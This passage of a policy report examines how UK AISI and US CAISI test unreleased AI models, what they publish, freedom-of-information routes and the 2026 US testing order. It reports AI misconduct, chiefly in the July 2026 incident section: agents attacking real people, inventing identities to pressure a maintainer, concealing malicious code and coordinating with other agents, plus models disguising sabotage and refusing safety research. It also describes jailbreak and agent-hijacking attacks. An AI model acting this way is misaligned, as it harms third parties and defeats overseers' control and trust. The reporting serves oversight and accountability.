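Claude Mythos Preview would be the fourth, since the institute published its results while only invited organisations had access to the model. Other entries list GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and several Chinese models, with no indication that the tests took place before release. No entry lists a Google model, despite the agreement with Google DeepMind.

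Four is a small number for a body that had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, although some were already public when it tested them. The count also excludes results that appeared only in a developer's system card, as the GPT-5.6 Sol findings did. The institute publishes its own full account in a minority of cases and has not explained how it chooses them.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account of the tests that included the Opus 4.5 snapshot. They asked models to work as coding assistants inside an imaginary AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but the snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on cases in which Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of those cases where it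 had reasoned about the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI first published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. It groups findings by subject, such as cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards and loss of control, and presents them as trends across many models. For example, the average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The newer of two unnamed models released six months apart took testers about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the older one. Legislators can use the report to see how fast AI is improving, but customers can't use it to find out which company has weaker safeguards.

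### Freedom of information

The public can seek the unpublished results mainly through requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Some of the act's exemptions fit those results better than others.

Section 41 protects information that a public body obtained from someone else in confidence, if disclosing it would give that person grounds to sue. It clearly covers documents a developer sends to the institute, such as a description of its safeguards. It is less clear whether it covers a test score, because the institute's staff produced the score themselves. In a 2006 case about an agreement between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal, which heard appeals under the act, held that the agreed terms were not information that one side had obtained from the other. A requester could argue that a score is similar, and the developer could reply that the score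 reveals something about a model it had shared in confidence. Section 41 is an absolute exemption, so officials need not apply the act's usual public interest test. They still have to consider the public interest to some extent, because it can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. It applies more clearly to test scores before a launch, when a poor result could drive customers to a rival, than a year later or after the developer has published similar figures in a system card. Under this section, officials must disclose the information unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger than the public interest in disclosure. They could plausibly argue for secrecy on the grounds that the institute cannot legally require developers to share models, and that developers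 would stop sharing them if their results came out.

The national security exemptions offer the strongest protection against disclosure. Section 24 allows officials to withhold information when national security requires it, and a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive proof of the need. Section 23 is wider still, exempting any information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it, with no public interest test. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so while its help may make a test more realistic, it may also make the results harder for the public to obtain.

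Officials can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the information if the answer would itself reveal something exempt. A campaigner who asks whether the institute tested a particular unreleased model might get this reply. Section 22A can cover research that officials still plan to publish, and section 27 can protect confidential information from another state, such as CAISI's contribution to a joint test.

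No well-known ruling has settled how these exemptions apply to the institute's test results. In the best-known AI-related request to its parent department, the magazine New Scientist obtained records in March 2025 of Kyle's official use of ChatGPT. They showed that the minister had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The release surprised many specialists in information law, but it is a weak precedent for test results because Kyle had used a public product and OpenAI had no secret to protect. Requesters have a better chance of obtaining administrative facts, such as how many models the institute tested in a year, how long it had with each one, and whether a developer asked for changes to a report.

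### The July 2026 testing incident

The institute voluntarily published its most damaging findings about its own work. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, beyond the exercise they had been set. The institute had been comparing two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The models had to break in and find a hidden piece of data. They had open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and the developers' cyber filters were off. The 19 actions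 occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained the software project and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

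The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody noticed for three days because the institute had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran. It also admitted to mistakes in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable without breaking the rules. In other runs, the agent had what it needed and misbehaved anyway. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

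The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and the systems that contain them. The NCSC helped with this first phase of the work. The institute also searched its old records for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by August, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

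On 23 October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise in simulation to study why the model had behaved as it did. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with poor justification, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers concluded that testers should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

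Anthropic published its own analysis of the transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. The analysis counts the same nine runs and notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

### Would a private evaluator have reported it?

No law on AI incidents required the institute to publish, but it had strong reasons to. The malicious code was already visible on a public website, where at least one person had questioned it. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI would all have learned of the incident anyway. The institute's minister answers to Parliament, and officials' emails about the incident would have been open to freedom of information requests. If the institute had concealed the incident and it had later come to light, that would have harmed the institute far more than the disclosure did. Publishing also let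 the institute present the episode as evidence of its value, and it described this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover.

A private evaluator would have felt some of the same pressure from GitHub and the maintainer, but none from Parliament or the Freedom of Information Act. Its contract might also have stopped it speaking, as OpenAI's 2025 terms could have done. An evaluator whose software had helped a model attack strangers would have had to worry about lawsuits, and its lawyers might well have advised it to say as little as possible. Under UK data protection law, organisations responsible for personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of a serious breach, but that duty does not cover most of what happened here.

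A case from the same summer is partly comparable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which the news site Forkast identifies as Irregular. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put it online.

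Anthropic announced the first three incidents on 30 July, after finding them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic, the evaluator's customer, both found the incidents and disclosed them. Irregular may have acted properly throughout, but under an arrangement like this one, the public depends on the developer's willingness to disclose incidents.

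METR, a private evaluator, has built its reputation on publishing awkward findings, so it would have more to lose from staying silent than a company that sells testing services. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, and the institute, a government body, said in August that it intended to ask METR to review the institute's own incidents.

The institute's openness is also a limited precedent because, as far as outsiders can tell, the exercise involved no classified information. If it had drawn on intelligence from the NCSC, ministers could lawfully have published much less.

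Government institutes and independent evaluators also work without common security standards. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, found the risks of giving outsiders access to advanced models "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

In October 2026 Narayan announced government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses compulsory. In Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks points out that the effect will depend on which organisations the law covers and how it defines an incident. If it covered only AI developers, they would still decide whether to report a problem in an outside evaluator's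 test. Extending it to evaluators such as Irregular and METR would give them a legal duty to report, which the institute itself did not have in July.

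## The US centre's testing agreements, 2024 to May 2026

Like UK AISI, CAISI cannot require developers to share unreleased models, so it gets access only when they agree. Between August 2024 and May 2026 it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta.

### The first two agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements, each agreeing a memorandum of understanding in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. They also provided for joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety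 improvements to both companies.

Like their British counterparts, the memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), so a company could stop sharing its models without breaking a contract, though doing so would be embarrassing. NIST did not say what counted as a major model, how long the institute would have with one, or whether a company had to wait for the results before launching. The tests of o1 that December took place under these terms, with access for a "limited period" of unstated length.

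### A new name and a new mission

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This complaint does not fit the institute well, because its agreements were voluntary and it had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone.

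The mission changed more than the stated reason suggests. Lutnick told CAISI to act as the industry's main point of contact in government and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to compare American models with those of adversaries, check the adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. Its mission still included voluntary agreements with developers.

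Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. MacKenzie has the better case on testing, because CAISI went on testing American models for much the same dangers, but Carvao's reading fits what CAISI has published since.

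### The revised agreements and the three of May 2026

CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic later revised their original memoranda. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* described a partnership that had recently expanded to cover the security of the company's products as well as dangerous capabilities. On 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. It gave no date, but the renegotiation must have finished after the plan came out in July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

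The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release, which was unexpected from an administration that had treated safety rules as an obstacle. Chris Fall had also just become director of CAISI, replacing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who left after four days, reportedly forced out by officials.

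NIST lists what the agreements allow:

- tests of models before the public can use them
- further tests after release, and other joint research
- testing in classified environments
- participation by evaluators from other parts of government.

NIST also notes that developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes do not. It does not say who decides.

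Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both institutes several versions of its models, from fully protected to unprotected. It also gave them early versions of its classifiers, the separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, along with the classifiers' live scores. Testers can use the scores to see whether a rephrased request came closer to getting through and adjust the next attempt, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal. Anthropic also shared internal documents, including a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on what its models must refuse.

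NIST's announcements summarise the agreements but do not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer can veto or edit a CAISI report, how long confidentiality lasts, or how much notice a company must give before a launch. More is known about the terms OpenAI imposes on private evaluators, because OpenAI published extracts from its contracts.

A campaigner could request the memoranda under the US Freedom of Information Act, since a federal agency holds them. The most likely obstacle is the exemption for confidential commercial information obtained from a company. The campaigner could reply, much as in Britain's Derry case, that neither side "obtained" terms they negotiated together. This request would be more likely to succeed than one for test results, and it would settle who can interfere with them.

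### Why testers need clearance

Like UK AISI, CAISI can consult people who know government secrets, and no contract with a developer can give a private evaluator that ability. Suppose a tester asks a model 50 questions about nuclear weapon design and gets 50 fluent replies. To mark them, the tester needs the right answers, most of which are secret under the US Atomic Energy Act from the moment they exist. A tester without clearance can count refusals but, however good their access to the model, cannot judge whether the other replies would help anyone build a bomb.

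The questions are also sensitive, because a weapons designer can learn from a well-chosen one what to worry about. Officials cannot type such a question into a chatbot running on a company's ordinary servers, and they must also treat a correct answer as secret. The developer must therefore place a copy of the model on a computer system that the government has approved for classified material. A developer ordinarily decides what an evaluator may repeat, but here officials may be unable to tell the developer what its own model got right.

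In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. A month later, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to pool the government's expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

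Members are supposed to lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together and hold joint exercises in which they attack a model to find its faults. Their work includes nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Under this arrangement, each agency doesn't have to negotiate separately with every developer, and developers don't have to explain the same model to officials from ten agencies.

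It is unclear how much CAISI's staff take part in the classified work. In a 2025 statement, Lutnick gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations and told it to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST's May 2026 announcement says only that the agreements support classified testing. Most likely, CAISI obtains the model and runs the unclassified tests, while agencies that already hold the classified information run the rest.

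### Nuclear weapons questions

The best-documented example of classified testing began outside CAISI's agreements. In April 2024, four months before signing with the institute, Anthropic started working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that NNSA specialists tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal information useful for making weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

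Unlike outsiders, the cleared specialists in a test like this can tell whether the model's answers are correct, whether it has combined public facts into something that is not public, and which questions draw out the most dangerous replies. The results apply only to the models and methods the specialists tried, so a later model needs a new test.

Almost none of this became public. Anthropic disclosed the agency, the models and the dates, but not the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Releasing even a score would be awkward, because a high one would show anyone seeking a weapon that the model could help. A list of the model's wrong answers would help them narrow down the right ones. A freedom of information request would fail for the same reasons.

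A by-product of the work did become public. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic would not share its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic wrote these from the agency's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.

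The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop, in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, put the total at more than 300, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, a 2% error rate would overwhelm staff with false alarms. Anthropic found some false alarms after deploying the classifier, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second stage of review, which looked at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

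Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects to the whole exercise. The institute's website summarises her view that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". Her objection depends on whether Claude can produce anything dangerous from public material alone. The NNSA's tests are the best available evidence on that point, but they are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can use them to support their case. The published accuracy figures do not settle the question, because they measure whether the classifier recognises a dangerous topic, which it could do perfectly even if the model had no dangerous information.

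### More than 40 evaluations, five reports

Nuclear secrecy explains only a small part of what CAISI leaves unpublished. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. By that date CAISI had published results in five reports on particular models:

- the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI, in November 2024
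- OpenAI's o1, with UK AISI, in December 2024
- three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in September 2025
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in December 2025
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026.

The list draws on NIST's index of the centre's publications and on two reports missing from it, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2. It leaves out general guidance and research on testing methods. The five reports listed cover less than one in eight of the more than 40 evaluations. The proportion may be lower, because NIST mentions 40 "such" evaluations right after describing what the agreements with developers allow, so the total may exclude the Chinese models. If so, CAISI had published two reports out of more than 40, or less than one in twenty.

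Both reports on American models predate the renaming, and all three since then concern Chinese models. The later entries in NIST's index also cover Chinese models, with assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and a joint evaluation with UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so that assessment appeared after the June 2026 order to stop publishing test results. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

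CAISI published these reports partly because the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* notes. NIST has announced no equivalent duty for American models. CAISI also needed no permission to test the DeepSeek and Moonshot models and had no confidentiality terms to respect, because the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

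CAISI gave its results on American models to the companies, which chose what to tell the public. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. CAISI staff at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but an attack that combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a technique that hides instructions in material the agent reads, worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the problem at once, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

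The repair was good for users, and publishing the flaws before it would have been reckless. But the public learned of them two months later, from an OpenAI post about the success of the partnership. NIST's account, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three short paragraphs that refer readers to the companies' websites for details. If CAISI had found a flaw that a company was slow to fix, or a risk that the company preferred not to discuss, neither account would have had to include it.

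### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro four days before it announced the three new agreements. The report shows how much the centre can disclose when it is free to. In April 2026 CAISI ran the model itself on rented cloud computers, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its setup, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Before seeing the results, it chose nine benchmarks in five subjects, including two that were not public.

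The table gives scores for six of the nine benchmarks and the overall rating.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
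| Expert-level science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5's predicted chance is about 93%.

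CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI also compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

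The finding that DeepSeek's own benchmarks made its model look stronger than it was is well supported. The eight-month figure is less certain, because most of the gap comes from three tests. Outsiders cannot rerun two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On the third, the hacking challenges, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a partial sample. The mathematics tests do little to distinguish the four models, which all scored 90% or more. Choosing different subjects, or weighting them differently, would have changed the eight-month figure.

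The report also lists American models' scores for comparison, so a legislator worried about those models can, for example, quote a US government figure for GPT-5.5's success at hacking challenges. In the later evaluation of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI went further and ran the American comparison models with their safeguards disabled.

These measures leave out safeguards, the area where CAISI has the deepest access to American models. In its September 2025 report, though, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 also covers that model's security and safeguards. The closest equivalent for an American model tested under the agreements is the November 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the two institutes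 found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. CAISI has published no such report on an American model since it was renamed, although Anthropic alone gave it several generations of classifiers to attack.

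## The US order of June 2026 to stop publishing test results

By June 2026 CAISI had gone 18 months without publishing a report on an American model. That month the White House took two steps that affected its work. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new system for testing AI models before release and did not mention CAISI. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The government has not released that instruction, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources.

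### What the executive order provides

The order, which appeared in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to build the new system:

- the Treasury
- the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency
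- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks.

The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the bodies that the three must consult. CAISI is part of NIST, so its influence over the system depends on how hard NIST's director argues on its behalf.

The departments' first task was to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This process deals only with cyber capabilities, and the order sets up no equivalent for biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests.

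The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to the model, and help officials choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

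The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", rather than 30 days before the public launch. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The order requires confidentiality and non-disclosure terms for the government's access, and these terms mainly protect developers. It neither requires nor forbids the government to publish the framework, the names of the models or the results.

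### Voluntary review and the pressure behind it

No company has to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) correctly called the process voluntary, but wrongly reported that the order instructs AI labs that they have up to 30 days to submit their models, when it gives instructions only to government agencies. *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (JURIST, 2026) also stressed that the process was voluntary, but wrongly counted the 30 days back from public release.

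Reports of a compulsory review may come partly from earlier plans. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published a month before the order, describes a plan under discussion that would have required the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. The signed order contains no such requirement.

Companies may still feel that they have little choice. The ban on compulsory licensing applies only to the section on testing, so the government keeps its other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and both went offline worldwide. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form". That is a fair summary, because a company can legally refuse to share a model, but the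 government has shown that it can take models off the market.

It is also unclear whether a developer could let an independent evaluator such as METR test the model during the government's 30 days. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the framework, describes the period in its *Complaint* (2026) as "exclusive access" before any other entity. The order does not use the word "exclusive" or mention independent evaluators. If the framework makes the access exclusive, METR and Apollo Research would have to wait until the government had finished, and could have less time before release than they had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

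### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. It linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within government.

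The Journal also reported a dispute inside the administration. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A struggle over which agency controls AI testing may therefore also have been a motive for the pause. Both motives could have played a part, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

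All of this rests on unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which neither confirms nor denies the instruction. CAISI later published nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports the report. But the pause was not complete from the start, because the assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after it began. Either the instruction had an exception for Chinese models or officials allowed one.

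CAISI's public record had already shrunk in May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed details of the three new testing agreements within a week of announcing them. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site.

The order and the instruction expose CAISI to politics in different ways. The order was a public document signed by the president, and critics can dispute its wording. The instruction apparently needed only a few officials, at least one of them outside the Commerce Department, and no published rule or contract entitled CAISI to refuse.

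### The arguments over secrecy

The case for secrecy is that a test report can help an attacker. A criminal group could learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model whether the model was worth stealing, which stages of a cyberattack it could carry out alone, and which requests got past its safeguards. The report could also reveal the tests, which would let a developer train its next model to score well and let a hostile state prepare for whatever the US government had failed to check.

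Testers already accept part of this argument. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on o1, and CAISI let OpenAI repair the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before the public heard about them. But both institutes made those decisions about particular findings after testing, while a general pause also stops reports that would help no attacker. Most of CAISI's published figures were average scores, which reveal little about how to carry out an attack.

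Other testers' results also continued to appear. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's system card included UK AISI's results on simulated network attacks. Stopping CAISI from publishing therefore kept little from attackers, but it deprived the public of the US government's own assessment of the model.

The exception for Chinese models is also hard to reconcile with the security argument. CAISI had already reported how easily testers could jailbreak DeepSeek's models. If publishing a weakness helps attackers, it helps them most with models like these, which anyone can download. The government could argue that businesses need a warning about unsafe products, which is a good reason to publish but applies to American products too.

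On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepts that the government should protect critical infrastructure and praises the NSA's expertise. His main argument is that open findings help other researchers and so strengthen the American AI industry. He also credits CAISI with exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses avoid them.

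The letter shows that the pause had critics in the president's own party, but Budd asks for less than campaigners might want. His only examples of useful reports are about Chinese models, so the administration could satisfy most of his argument by publishing those and continuing to withhold results on American ones. A senator's letter also has no legal force, and CAISI's reports on American models did not resume.

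### The unpublished framework

The departments' 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order classified the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Asked about this, the official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

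The next day officials went through the framework with companies. Forlini listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with smaller firms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. Companies that were not invited could not tell whether the rules would apply to their models. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, which matters to the UK because its institute depends on early access to American models.

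Criticism came from people who disagree about most other AI policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, argued that a secret testing regime violated the rule of law and risked becoming as prescriptive as licensing. In September two technology policy nonprofits, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led a letter asking Trump to release the framework. The letter praises the administration's efforts to promote safe AI before making this request (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed it.

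In a letter released in August by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked for an unclassified account of how the administration decides to restrict access to a model, with a classified annex if necessary. The government could divide the testing framework in the same way, publishing the procedure, including who can take part and how long testing lasts, and keeping the benchmarks secret. But on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

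Developers could therefore read the rules that governed their testing, but the public could not. Nobody outside the process could check whether the framework allows the government to publish results, whether a company can object, or whether independent evaluators have any role.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, which describes its mission as preventing the US from becoming more authoritarian, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. It asked them to speed up their replies. On 1 September it sued all four in the federal court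 in Washington, asking the court to order them to do so.

The nonprofit asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It argued that the records would soon be out of date, because companies released new models every few weeks or months and each release was a new use of unpublished rules. Congress also had to decide whether to renew a law GOLD EAGLE depended on, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats.

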